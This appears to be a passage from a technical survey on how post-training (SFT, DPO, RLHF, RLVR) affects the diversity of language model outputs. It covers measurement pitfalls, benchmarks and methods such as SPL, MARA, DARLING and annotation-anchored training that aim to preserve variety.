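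Some extra duplication occurs just because a model produces more valid outputs. If ten ideas are equally likely, 8 valid draws contain 5.7 different ideas on average, or 71% of the draws, while 15 contain 7.9, or 53%. To avoid this effect, Shypula and colleagues measured the share of pairs of valid programs that differ in meaning, which has the same expected value for any number of draws. That share also fell, so the valid programs did become less diverse.

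In the valid-only rows, which include only working programs, preference tuning barely changed variety of structure but sharply reduced variety of meaning. Much of the apparent loss of form probably came from the disappearance of broken programs. These results suggest a different picture from the paper's conclusion that preference tuning reduces variety of form while preserving variety of content.

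The RL column does not isolate preference fine-tuning in the sense used here, because Tülu 3's reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards and followed DPO. However, the RL models had slightly lower effective diversity than the corresponding DPO models (−0.14, not significant), which suggests that DPO had already produced most of the gain over SFT. The DPO column probably looks weaker because it also includes the older Tülu 2 models, some of which gained less.

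The definition of meaning oddly treats a program that doubles a number and one that triples it as different ideas, but two quite different sorting algorithms as the same idea. Differences in output format could also inflate the count, so Shypula and colleagues repeated the test with every program required to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers. The gain in effective diversity over SFT remained, at 1.04.

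Which model gives more distinct valid ideas can also depend on how many samples the user draws. Suppose an SFT model has 40 equally likely ideas and half its outputs are valid, while a tuned model has 10 equally likely ideas and 95% of its outputs are valid. In 16 samples, the tuned model gives 8.0 distinct valid ideas on average and the SFT model gives 7.3. In 64 samples, the tuned model gives almost all of its 10 ideas on average, while the SFT model gives 22.1.

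### Stories and brainstorming

Shypula and colleagues also tested ten creative writing prompts. No program can check a story, so they relied on a language model to judge quality and similarity. They report a moderate gain in effective diversity for preference-tuned models over SFT models (d = 0.62 by one version of the score and 0.58 by another). The raw scores they publish for natural-language tasks show a gain in some models but not in others. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter models with no examples in the prompt, in percent:

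| Model | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 32.2 | 69.7 | 9.9 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 58.6 | 60.2 | 19.8 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 88.8 | 30.7 | 18.1 |
| Tülu 3 after RL | 90.7 | 24.8 | 19.0 |

SFT doubled effective diversity. DPO then raised quality by half and cut diversity by half, so effective diversity fell slightly. One version of the score multiplies a pair's diversity rating by the quality ratings of both texts, so quality counts twice. A moderate improvement in quality can then offset a large loss of diversity. Whether a user should accept that trade depends on the purpose. An editor choosing one story from five might accept it, but a teacher collecting varied examples for a class might not.

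In a similar test with ten brainstorming prompts, preference tuning considerably reduced diversity measured without regard to quality (−1.64) and raised quality only modestly (0.37). Effective diversity hardly changed (0.15 by one version of the score and −0.02 by another, neither significant). People want many ideas when they brainstorm, and preference tuning did not clearly provide more of them than SFT.

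An average judgement of similarity can also miss ways that good stories become alike. For example, *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, found that emotional arcs and openings became less varied even after training designed to preserve diversity. The paper points out that researchers had judged such training by differences in wording and embeddings, which may not capture these patterns.

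This result is hard to explain as the removal of failures. A story that opens with dialogue isn't generally worse than one that opens with a description, and a sad ending isn't a mistake. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the preference data contains slight, unstated preferences for certain patterns, which training amplifies. The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how this could happen. If labellers prefer one type of opening 55% of the time and the reference model uses two types equally often, the optimum at β = 0.1 uses the preferred type about 88% of the time. The stories would then be much more uniform as a collection, though each might be slightly more appealing.

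*Narrative Flattening* (2026) likewise finds that post-training compresses the themes, emotions and style of fiction. It argues that variation in these features is part of the task of creative writing and should not be treated as noise. It also cites West and Potts, who found that base models outperformed aligned versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. In such cases variety is part of quality, and a quality test that ignores it will favour the tuned model.

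### How much variety does a task need?

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that no single definition of diversity suits every task. They divide prompts into eight categories and specify what counts as a meaningful difference in each. Answers to a mathematics problem may differ in method but not in the final result, while two stories should differ in elements such as plot or setting. Answers to a question with one right answer, such as which Spanish-speaking country is the largest, should not differ.

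Variety can be a fault when a question has only one correct answer, because if two answers differ, at least one is wrong. When Jain and colleagues raised the temperature or used a general instruction to be diverse, five responses to such a question contained about two different answers on average.

To check that their categories match what people notice, they showed 22 people 105 pairs of responses from GPT-4o. Half the participants judged whether a user would find the two responses meaningfully different, and the other half applied the definition for the relevant category. The two groups' majority votes correlated at 0.90. Judgments from language models using the category definitions correlated with the unguided group's votes at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for differences in vocabulary.

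The advantage varied by category. On single-answer questions, embedding distance scored only 0.43, because it counts a reworded answer as a different one. On creative writing, it scored 0.79, higher than two of the three guided judges. The study left out mathematics because the participants lacked the expertise. It had only 15 pairs per category, so the differences between categories are better supported than the ranking of measures within any one of them.

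Jain and colleagues also report preliminary experiments in which meaningful diversity did not necessarily collapse during alignment, even though earlier studies had found that token entropy fell. This result is consistent with the objection that some measured losses are harmless. It is also compatible with the story findings, because a model can keep its variety on one kind of task and lose it on another.

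### Why narrowing matters for repeated attempts

Narrowing among good outputs has a practical cost when someone can draw many samples and check them. For coding and mathematics, researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If p is the probability of solving a problem in one attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A benchmark score is an average over problems. Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%. Its average score is 26% with one attempt per problem and 99.7% with 256, where one correct attempt is enough. Training then makes the model favour one approach, which works on the first problem but almost never on the second, so the success rates per attempt become 90% and 0.02%. The average score rises to 45% with one attempt but falls to about 52% with 256. The unusual approaches that the model dropped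 were mostly wrong, but it had needed them to solve the second problem.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found this pattern in RL with verifiable rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem in each of 20 passes through the data and no KL penalty. The averages on two harder benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, were:

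| Stage | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 passes added almost nothing to single-attempt accuracy and cost nearly five points at 256 attempts.

Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to training on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it within 256, so more training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks.

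A model can learn to solve new problems even as its average score falls. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable during training. A larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solvable, which hid the gain in the average. A model could also lose all but one correct solution to every problem without lowering its pass@k, so a stable pass@k does not prove that variety survived.

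RL with verifiable rewards is not preference fine-tuning, so these losses don't show how much diversity preference fine-tuning removes. But the same arithmetic applies to any model that people sample many times, including one that preference fine-tuning has made less diverse. The experiments also cover only one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ for other data or model sizes.

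### Matching the measure to the task

A sensible rule is to set a standard of quality first, then measure only the differences that the task leaves open. Applied to the categories that Jain and colleagues propose, it gives these choices:

| Task | Useful variety | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Question with one right answer | None | Accuracy alone |
| Question with several right answers | Different correct answers | Number of distinct correct answers |
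| Random choice, such as rolling a die | Outcomes in the right proportions | Distance from the intended distribution |
| Mathematics problem | Methods of solution | Accuracy and number of distinct correct methods; pass@k if someone can check many attempts |
| Open-ended problem-solving or design | Workable solutions | Effective semantic diversity at the number of samples a user would draw |
| Question about history or society | Accurate perspectives | Number of well-supported perspectives, after checking the facts |
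| Creative writing | Plot, tone, emotional arc, opening | Variety of these features among stories of acceptable quality |
| Advice or opinion | Points of view | Coverage of the views in a chosen population |

For open-ended problems and creative writing, researchers should also report how much the acceptable outputs differ from one another. Otherwise, a higher success rate can hide a loss of variety among those outputs, as it did with the programs. For advice and opinion, researchers should count the views within each answer as well as across answers, because one answer can present several.

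## How should a before-and-after comparison be run?

A fair comparison samples two checkpoints under the same conditions, one from just before a training stage and one from just after, and scores the same outputs for both variety and quality. A reader can judge a published comparison by the same steps:

1. State which kind of diversity is at issue: per-prompt, across-prompt, between models, or coverage of a population.
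2. Choose prompts that allow many good answers, before looking at any outputs.
3. Pick two checkpoints that differ by one training stage.
4. Fix the number of outputs per prompt, the length limit and the prompt format, and sample both models at several temperatures.
5. Score every output for quality, and count refusals separately.
6. Use at least one measure each of form, meaning and coverage, first on all outputs and then on equal numbers of acceptable ones.
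7. Resample the prompts to get an interval for the difference between the models.

Most requests to a chatbot have few good answers, so suitable prompts have to be selected. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pick out requests with many valid answers from real ChatGPT conversations, then labelled 100 requests themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 85%. Checking whether the prompts occur in the training data also helps, since a model may repeat an answer it learned there. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports an overlap of 7% to 30% with the fine-tuning data for six of its 15 tasks, although the results on those tasks followed the same pattern as the rest.

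The number of outputs per prompt should reflect how many a user would draw, and it must be the same for both models. Adding prompts usually narrows the confidence interval more than adding outputs per prompt, because outputs for the same prompt are all affected by that prompt's peculiarities.

Form, meaning and coverage need separate measures because they can move in opposite directions, as wording and meaning often did in the Olmo 3 models. A paper that reports only one of these measures can't support a claim about diversity in general.

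### Which temperature?

Running both models at the same temperature shows how training changed the distribution, while running each at its best temperature shows what users gain or lose if they adjust the setting. Either method gives only one point per model, which isn't enough to tell whether training simply reduced variety or exchanged it for quality.

Suppose that at a temperature of 1, 60% of a base model's outputs pass a quality test and their mean embedding distance is 0.45. For the tuned model, 90% pass and the mean distance is 0.28, so it looks much less diverse. Lowering the base model's temperature to 0.6 and raising the tuned model's to 1.4 gives both a pass rate of 80%. The mean distance is then 0.30 for the base model and 0.36 for the tuned model, so the tuned model is more diverse at equal quality.

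*Language GANs Falling Short* (2018) proposed comparing models with a temperature sweep, which means sampling each model at several temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. If one model's curve lies above the other's throughout, that model is more diverse at every level of quality. If the curves cross, which model is more diverse depends on how much quality the user needs.

*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) gives a mathematical reason for using temperature. It proves that, among all distributions over whole texts with a given entropy, applying temperature to a model's distribution over whole texts gives the highest average log-probability under the original model. A temperature sweep would therefore trace the best possible trade-off between diversity and quality if log-probability measured quality perfectly and software applied temperature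 to whole texts. In practice, log-probability differs from people's judgements, and software applies temperature one token at a time. The paper's human raters preferred top-p sampling to token-level temperature, so the top-p threshold is worth sweeping as well.

*Control the Temperature* (2025) draws 25 outputs per prompt, plots accuracy against diversity among the correct outputs, and summarizes the curve by the area under it. However, a model whose accuracy covers a wider range can have a larger area without being more diverse at any given accuracy. Measuring the area only over the accuracy range that both models reach avoids this problem.

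Temperature sweeps multiply the work in a study, and they may be unnecessary for some purposes. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) found that most models kept their rank on diversity as the temperature changed, and they used a temperature of 0.6 for their other experiments. A stable ranking shows which model is more varied at equal temperature, but not by how much or whether the difference remains at equal quality.

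### What can distort the scores?

Preference fine-tuning often makes answers longer, which can distort a comparison of diversity. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Barrow and colleagues, 2024) measured repetition with a compression ratio, which is the size of all the texts joined together divided by their size after compression with gzip. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety. A set of news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.62, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 2.37. After the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same story, both sets scored 2.27. Cutting also reversed the order of the two most repetitive models, StableLM and Llama-2. But it discards any repetition late in the longer texts, so a study should report text lengths and scores both with and without cutting.

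Refusals can raise or lower a diversity score. A tuned model that always refuses in the same words has zero diversity, but one that refuses half the time may score higher than it did before tuning. Suppose 16 answers have a mean embedding distance of 0.5. If eight of them become identical refusals, each at a distance of 0.8 from the remaining answers, the mean rises to 0.54, although the user now has half as many answers.

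Embedding-based measures can also give high diversity scores to garbled or irrelevant text, so researchers should first test a measure on three sets of text: paraphrases of one answer, clearly different answers written by people, and sentences with their words shuffled. If the shuffled sentences score highest, researchers should use the measure only on outputs that have passed a quality filter.

Quality scores have their own biases. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a text is to another language model, and *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively with Discrete Diffusion for Language* (2026) warns that a generator can get an artificially good score by collapsing its entropy. A reward model similar to the one used in tuning is also a poor judge, because tuning has already pushed the model towards outputs that such a reward model favours. If the judge is a language model, scoring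 each output separately, without revealing which model wrote it, removes position bias but not the judge's preference for a particular style. A sample of human ratings can show whether that preference affects the result.

The choice of quality score can change the conclusion. When Jain and colleagues compared ways of getting varied answers from GPT-4o, more varied vocabulary came with much lower reward-model scores. When they instead measured task-specific diversity and had language models grade quality against a checklist for each prompt, the trade-off almost disappeared. But the checklist grades ran only from 1 to 5, so small losses in quality may not have shown up.

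### Chat templates

A chat assistant normally receives each request inside a chat template, while a base model receives plain text. If researchers follow both conventions, they change the prompt format along with the model.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, measured the effect of the format alone by giving the same fine-tuned models the same instructions with and without a template. They tested five models on six tasks in commonsense writing and story completion, with 512 prompts per task and ten responses per prompt, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. Averaging their published embedding distances over the six tasks gives:

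| Model | With template | Plain instruction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.218 | 0.312 | 43% |
| Tulu-3-8B-SFT | 0.412 | 0.503 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.182 | 0.311 | 71% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.245 | 0.392 | 60% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.246 | 0.336 | 37% |

Tulu-3-8B-SFT had been through SFT but not preference fine-tuning, so a template can reduce variety without it.

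In three further tasks, Yun and colleagues asked each model for 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations, and measured the entropy of the topics, places or titles. Across all nine tasks, plain instructions gave more variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. The entropy figures are hard to interpret because the paper defines them as normalized, which would limit them to 1, but many are above 2 and one is above 4.8.

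Replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of the variety. Raising the temperature increased variety less with a template than without one.

These diversity scores include bad outputs, which plain instructions can make more common. In a separate experiment, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template, then tested it with and without the template. Removing the template lowered its score from 39% to 24% on school mathematics and from 31% to 16% on following checkable instructions, but raised it from 16% to 30% on programming. A version fine-tuned and tested on plain instructions scored 44% and 31% on the first two tests, and its outputs were nearly as varied as those of the first version without the template. Plain prompts therefore don't always lower quality, and part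 of the problem is the mismatch between training with a template and testing without one.

Other studies agree that conversation templates reduce diversity, but not on how they affect quality. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that a template lowered both diversity and quality compared with giving the model text to continue. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) repeated the metaphor test from the "hivemind" dispute on 14 models. With templates, most answers compared time to rivers or weaving. Without them, the models also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow. The template may therefore also account for some of the similarity between models.

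*LLM DNA* (2025) argues that omitting templates makes comparisons between base and chat models fairer. Its evidence is that doing so improved predictions of which models are related by 1% to 3%, which says little about diversity. Plain text for both models does isolate the change in the weights, but few people use an assistant that way. Testing the tuned model in both formats answers both questions, because the total difference splits into two parts:

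$$D_{\text{base, plain}} - D_{\text{tuned, template}} = \big(D_{\text{base, plain}} - D_{\text{tuned, plain}}\big) + \big(D_{\text{tuned, plain}} - D_{\text{tuned, template}}\big)$$

The first part is the effect of training under a plain prompt, and the second is the effect of the template on the tuned model. Comparing an SFT model with its DPO successor is simpler because both can use the template they were trained with.

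### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer applies DPO to a base model without SFT. Researchers write 200 prompts, each asking for a short-story premise on a different subject. They draw 20 outputs per prompt from both the base model and the DPO model, at a temperature of 1 and in the same plain-text format. Raters who don't know which model wrote each output mark it as acceptable or not, then group outputs that share an idea.

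For one prompt, the base model gives eight acceptable premises that contain seven ideas, one of them twice. The tuned model gives 19 acceptable premises that also contain seven ideas, which occur 7, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Both models therefore have the same effective semantic diversity, 7/20, even though the tuned model repeats ideas more often in its acceptable premises.

To compare equal numbers, the researchers calculate how many ideas a random selection of m acceptable outputs would contain on average:

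$$E_m = \sum_c \left[ 1 - \binom{n - n_c}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m} \right]$$

Here n is the number of acceptable outputs, and n_c is how many of them express idea c. The fraction is the chance that the selection misses idea c. With m = 5, the base model scores 4.6 and the tuned model 3.6.

Both models give at least five acceptable outputs on 180 of the 200 prompts. The averages over those 180 are:

| Measure | Base | Tuned | Base minus tuned | 95% interval |
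|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct outputs among all 20 | 18.2 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 9.2 to 10.4 |
| Acceptable outputs among 20 | 9.1 | 18.6 | −9.5 | −10.2 to −8.8 |
| Distinct acceptable ideas among 20 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 to 0.9 |
| Distinct ideas in 5 acceptable outputs | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |

To get the intervals, the researchers draw 180 prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's outputs from both models together, and recalculate the average difference. They repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Treating the 3,600 outputs from each model as independent would usually make the intervals too narrow. (Across-prompt diversity needs a different method, because drawing a prompt twice puts duplicates in the set and lowers its score.)

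Most of the variety that DPO removed was unacceptable text, so the drop of more than half in the first row is misleading on its own. The data support this claim: "At a temperature of 1, on prompts where both models gave at least five acceptable premises, five acceptable premises contained an average of 0.8 fewer distinct ideas after DPO (95% interval 0.6 to 1.0)."

The results don't show whether someone who draws 20 outputs gets fewer usable ideas, because the interval for that change runs from a small gain to a loss of 0.9. The researchers should also report the 20 prompts they left out, which were probably harder for the base model. Resampling prompts doesn't account for random variation between training runs, so a claim about DPO in general would need several runs. A full study would add a temperature sweep, a measure of wording and a comparison with premises written by people.

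### Benchmarks and tools

NoveltyBench is a convenient starting point for measuring per-prompt diversity. It has 1,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and 100 that its developers wrote. Each of those 100 has eight human answers, which could serve as a small reference set for coverage, although the eight people all worked or studied at one institution. The standard test draws ten outputs per prompt at a temperature of 1. A classifier then groups outputs that a user would find equivalent, and the distinct score is the number of groups.

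The benchmark also has a utility score, which combines variety and quality:

$$U = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, \mathbb{1}[\text{output } i \text{ is new}]\; u_i$$

Here u is an output's quality from 1 to 10, k is the number of outputs, and p = 0.8 is the assumed chance that a user asks for another output. Ten different answers of quality 4 give a utility of 4.0. Three different answers of quality 8, followed by seven repeats, give about 4.4. Utility can rise while variety falls, so it can't replace the distinct score.

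The classifier is a weak point. Zhang and colleagues report 79% accuracy on 100 test pairs, though an appendix gives 71%. If it made independent errors 20% of the time in each direction, ten identical answers would score about 2 on average, and ten completely different answers about 5.5. Real errors are probably less damaging, since one model scored 6.7, but errors of this kind would make a loss of diversity look smaller than it is. Jain and colleagues found that the classifier's correlation with human judgement was 0.60, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance. On questions with several correct answers, the classifier's correlation was only 0.13, and comparing the answers directly would work better.

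Researchers need to run both of their checkpoints through the same version of the benchmark code, because published scores can differ between sources. As of August 2025, every entry on the NoveltyBench leaderboard dated from March 2025, and every "distinct" score was exactly 1 higher than in the revised paper. GPT-4o had 3.88 on the leaderboard and 2.88 in the paper. This difference changes the ratios between models' scores but not the gaps. Neither set of scores shows a diversity cost, because all 20 models are finished assistants.

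Shaib and colleagues provide a free Python package, diversity, for measuring variety of form, and a website that highlights repeated phrases. They recommend reporting text length with four scores: the compression ratio, the same ratio for sequences of parts of speech, self-BLEU, and self-repetition, which counts runs of four words that recur in other outputs. The package also includes embedding-based measures. They designed the scores for outputs to different prompts, so a study of per-prompt diversity should apply them to each prompt's outputs separately. Self-BLEU and other pairwise scores are slow on large collections, taking an estimated 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 texts, but they are practical for a set of 20 outputs.

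For image models, DivGenBench tests the diversity of faces, style, layout and tone. For language models, the Olmo 3 checkpoints already provide pairs of models one training stage apart. The code from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* is public, so other researchers can repeat its comparison with new prompts or measures.

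## Can language models be trained or prompted to keep their variety?

Researchers have made tuned models' outputs more varied by changing the training objective, the reward, the data, the weights or the prompt. In several experiments quality held steady or rose, so at least part of the usual loss of diversity is avoidable. It is harder to tell how much, because some studies used a measure of variety close to what the training had optimized.

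### Separating the two halves of the KL penalty

The KL penalty rewards entropy and also favours outputs that the reference model finds likely. Ordinary RLHF gives both effects the same weight, β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own weight, α:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi) + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)]$$

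Setting α equal to β gives back the standard objective. If a share p of labellers prefers answer A to answer B, the odds at the optimum are

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)^{\beta/\alpha} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

In the earlier case, 80% of labellers prefer A, the reference model gives both answers equally often, and β is 0.1. If α is also 0.1, the tuned model gives A 99.9999% of the time. This falls to 99.9% when α is 0.2, 94% when α is 0.5, and 80% when α is 1, which matches the share of labellers who prefer A.

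Raising β to 1 in ordinary RLHF would also give 80% here, but only because the reference model is evenly split. In the earlier example, where the reference model gives A just 10% of the time, ordinary RLHF with β = 1 gives A about 31% of the time. SPL with α = 1 and β = 0.1 gives A about 76%, because the exponent β/α shrinks the reference model's 9-to-1 odds in favor of B to about 1.25 to 1.

Like DPO, SPL can train directly on pairs of a chosen answer y and a rejected answer y′. It minimizes

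$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')}\right)$$

With an evenly split reference model, the second term is zero. Over many 80/20 comparisons, the loss is lowest when α times the model's log-odds equals log 4, or 1.39. This requires log-odds of 13.9 (about a million to one) at α = 0.1, but only 6.9 (about a thousand to one) at α = 0.2.

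Slocum and colleagues tested SPL by fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct on HH-RLHF and drawing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality, and compared SPL at various values of α with DPO at various temperatures. SPL gave the better trade-off in all nine plots. In six of them it also beat every other sampling method they tried, including top-p. The diversity measures were embedding distance and a language model's ratings of disagreement and content, none of which SPL optimizes. (One of the quality measures, likelihood under the reference model, is part of its objective.)

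In mathematics, SPL helped only on hard problems. With 128 attempts at the hardest school problems in GSM8K, SPL beat DPO by 10% and DPO at a raised temperature by 4%. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

In theory, SPL's optimum is the DPO optimum with a temperature of α/β applied to whole texts. That alone doesn't explain why SPL produces better text than ordinary per-token temperature, because the two kinds of temperature would have the same effect if each token's probabilities didn't depend on the tokens before it. The training data may matter more, since preference pairs contain few garbled answers and so give SPL little opportunity to learn to produce them, whereas raising the temperature makes every improbable token more likely.

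Slocum and colleagues found that SPL still lowered quality at high settings and worked best somewhere between DPO and a proportional split. Matching the labellers' split requires an α of 1, which is a whole-text temperature of 10 when β is 0.1.

### Paying more for rare good answers

SPL only softens an imbalance that the reference model already has. If the reference model gives one correct solution 15 times as often as another, doubling α relative to β reduces the ratio to about 4 to 1. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which GX-Chen and colleagues propose, aims to remove the imbalance completely. It picks a good output z that the reference model produces often and uses it to set the reward of every other good output y:

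$$\tilde r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

With β = 0.1, the rarer solution gets an extra 0.1 × log 15, or about 0.27, while bad outputs get no bonus. At the optimum, this exactly cancels the 15-to-1 imbalance, and the two solutions become equally likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased diversity with no loss of quality in language models, both with and without verifiable rewards, and in a model that designs molecules. Its reward contains no diversity score, so the gains don't come from optimizing the diversity measure. However, MARA evens out probability across texts rather than ideas. An awkward rewording of a common solution earns a bonus just as a rare solution does, because both are improbable under the reference model. And training can't reward a rare solution until the model has produced it.

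### Putting diversity into the reward

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, reward differences in meaning directly. Their method, DARLING, has four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a prompt, eight in the main experiments.
2. A classifier decides, for each pair, whether the two answers are equivalent.
3. Each answer gets a diversity score, the share of the other answers that differ from it.
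4. The training software multiplies this score by the answer's quality reward, then subtracts the group's average to get the advantage.

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, two of which use the same pun on "bug". With invented quality scores, the calculation is:

| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage, quality only | Advantage, DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun on "bug" | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
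| Same pun, reworded | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Another good joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| A weak joke | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.35 |

Training on quality alone would favour the pun most strongly, whereas DARLING favours the other good joke. DARLING still makes the weak joke less likely, even though no other response resembles it.

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), which Lanchantin and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to DPO by changing how developers choose the pairs. They sample many answers to a prompt, score them for quality, and label the rarest good answer as chosen and the most common poor answer as rejected. If most good answers to a request for a shade of blue are "azure" and one is "cerulean", training favours "cerulean".

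Li and colleagues trained Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot users. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o judges the answers, and the number of distinct answers among ten on NoveltyBench:

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| after GRPO on quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| after DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| after DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
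| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| after GRPO on quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| after DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING therefore improved quality without the loss of variety that GRPO caused. It gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than GRPO at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 for both model sizes, so raising GRPO's temperature would not have matched DARLING's results. But both starting models had already been trained as assistants, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the variety lost in that earlier training DARLING could have preserved.

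The distinct score is also close to what DARLING optimizes, because DARLING's classifier was trained on the same human annotations as NoveltyBench's. Mathematics provides a more independent test. Qwen3-4B-Base trained with DARLING solved 61.0% of competition problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 53.4% when trained with GRPO. Its success rate on single attempts was also higher, at 26.9% compared with 23.4%.

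Some of DARLING's advantage comes from a separate change, which is that it omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With the division restored, the 8-billion-parameter model gave only 3.35 distinct answers. Removing the division from GRPO raised GRPO's win rate to 52.6%, which cuts DARLING's lead in quality to less than three points but leaves most of its lead in variety.

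The results also depend on how diversity is scored. When Li and colleagues rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of differences in meaning, the Llama model gave 3.59 distinct answers. In the mathematics experiments, the models often earned this reward by switching to another language or commenting on how hard the problem was.

### A retraining by another group

*Forty Shades of Blue*, a paper from September 2026, includes an independent test of both methods. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) retrains them on Qwen3-8B and measures mean embedding distance on four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, along with accuracy on seven general benchmarks. These are the averages with the model's visible reasoning switched off:

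| Model | Embedding distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 62.9% |
| DARLING, original recipe | 0.229 | 62.7% |
| DARLING, new training data | 0.312 | 57.9% |
| DivPO | 0.271 | 66.2% |
| MoDA | 0.419 | 73.2% |

DARLING again increased variety, this time on a measure it doesn't optimize. But DivPO beat the original DARLING recipe on both counts, whereas DARLING had ranked higher for quality in Li and colleagues' experiments. DARLING's average accuracy held steady, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 82% to 55%, while its scores on two other benchmarks rose by about 20 points each.

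The high figure for DARLING with new data comes mostly from one test, writing abstracts for future research papers. The distance on that test rose from 0.155 to 0.541, but the quality score fell from 4.25 to 2.33, so much of the added variety probably came from bad output.

MoDA, the paper's own method, trains one model to answer under numbered roles, with instructions such as "You are role 3", and rewards each answer for its embedding distance from the nearest answer under another role. Only answers above a quality threshold earn this reward. MoDA therefore leads the table on a measure close to the one it optimized. Its results also depend on the setting. With visible reasoning switched on, its embedding distance on NoveltyBench rose from 0.258 to 0.800, but quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

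### Changing the data

Since SFT often causes much of the loss of variety, a remedy at the preference stage may come too late. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) try to protect variety earlier, starting with the base model's training. In their method, annotation-anchored training, a language model first tags the base model's training documents with details such as topic, location and the people named. The base model learns to predict these tags along with the text. During SFT, the example answers also have tags, but the developers exclude the tags from the training loss. The model learns to write an answer that fits a given set of tags without learning to prefer the narrow range of tags in the SFT data. When someone uses the model, it generates tags first and then the answer.

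Springer and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters and sampled stories at a temperature of 1. They measured entropy over features such as genre, location and the main character's name:

| Model size | Base | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
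| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

At the largest size, average accuracy on nine knowledge and reasoning benchmarks was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% after ordinary SFT. Raising the temperature of the ordinary SFT model lowered the quality of its stories and, past a certain point, stopped making them more varied.

The measure of variety in the stories is close to what the method preserves. The same language model wrote the tags and labelled the finished stories, and some of the features overlap. However, the anchored models also gave more varied responses to three sets of chat prompts, as measured by embedding distance, which is a more independent check.

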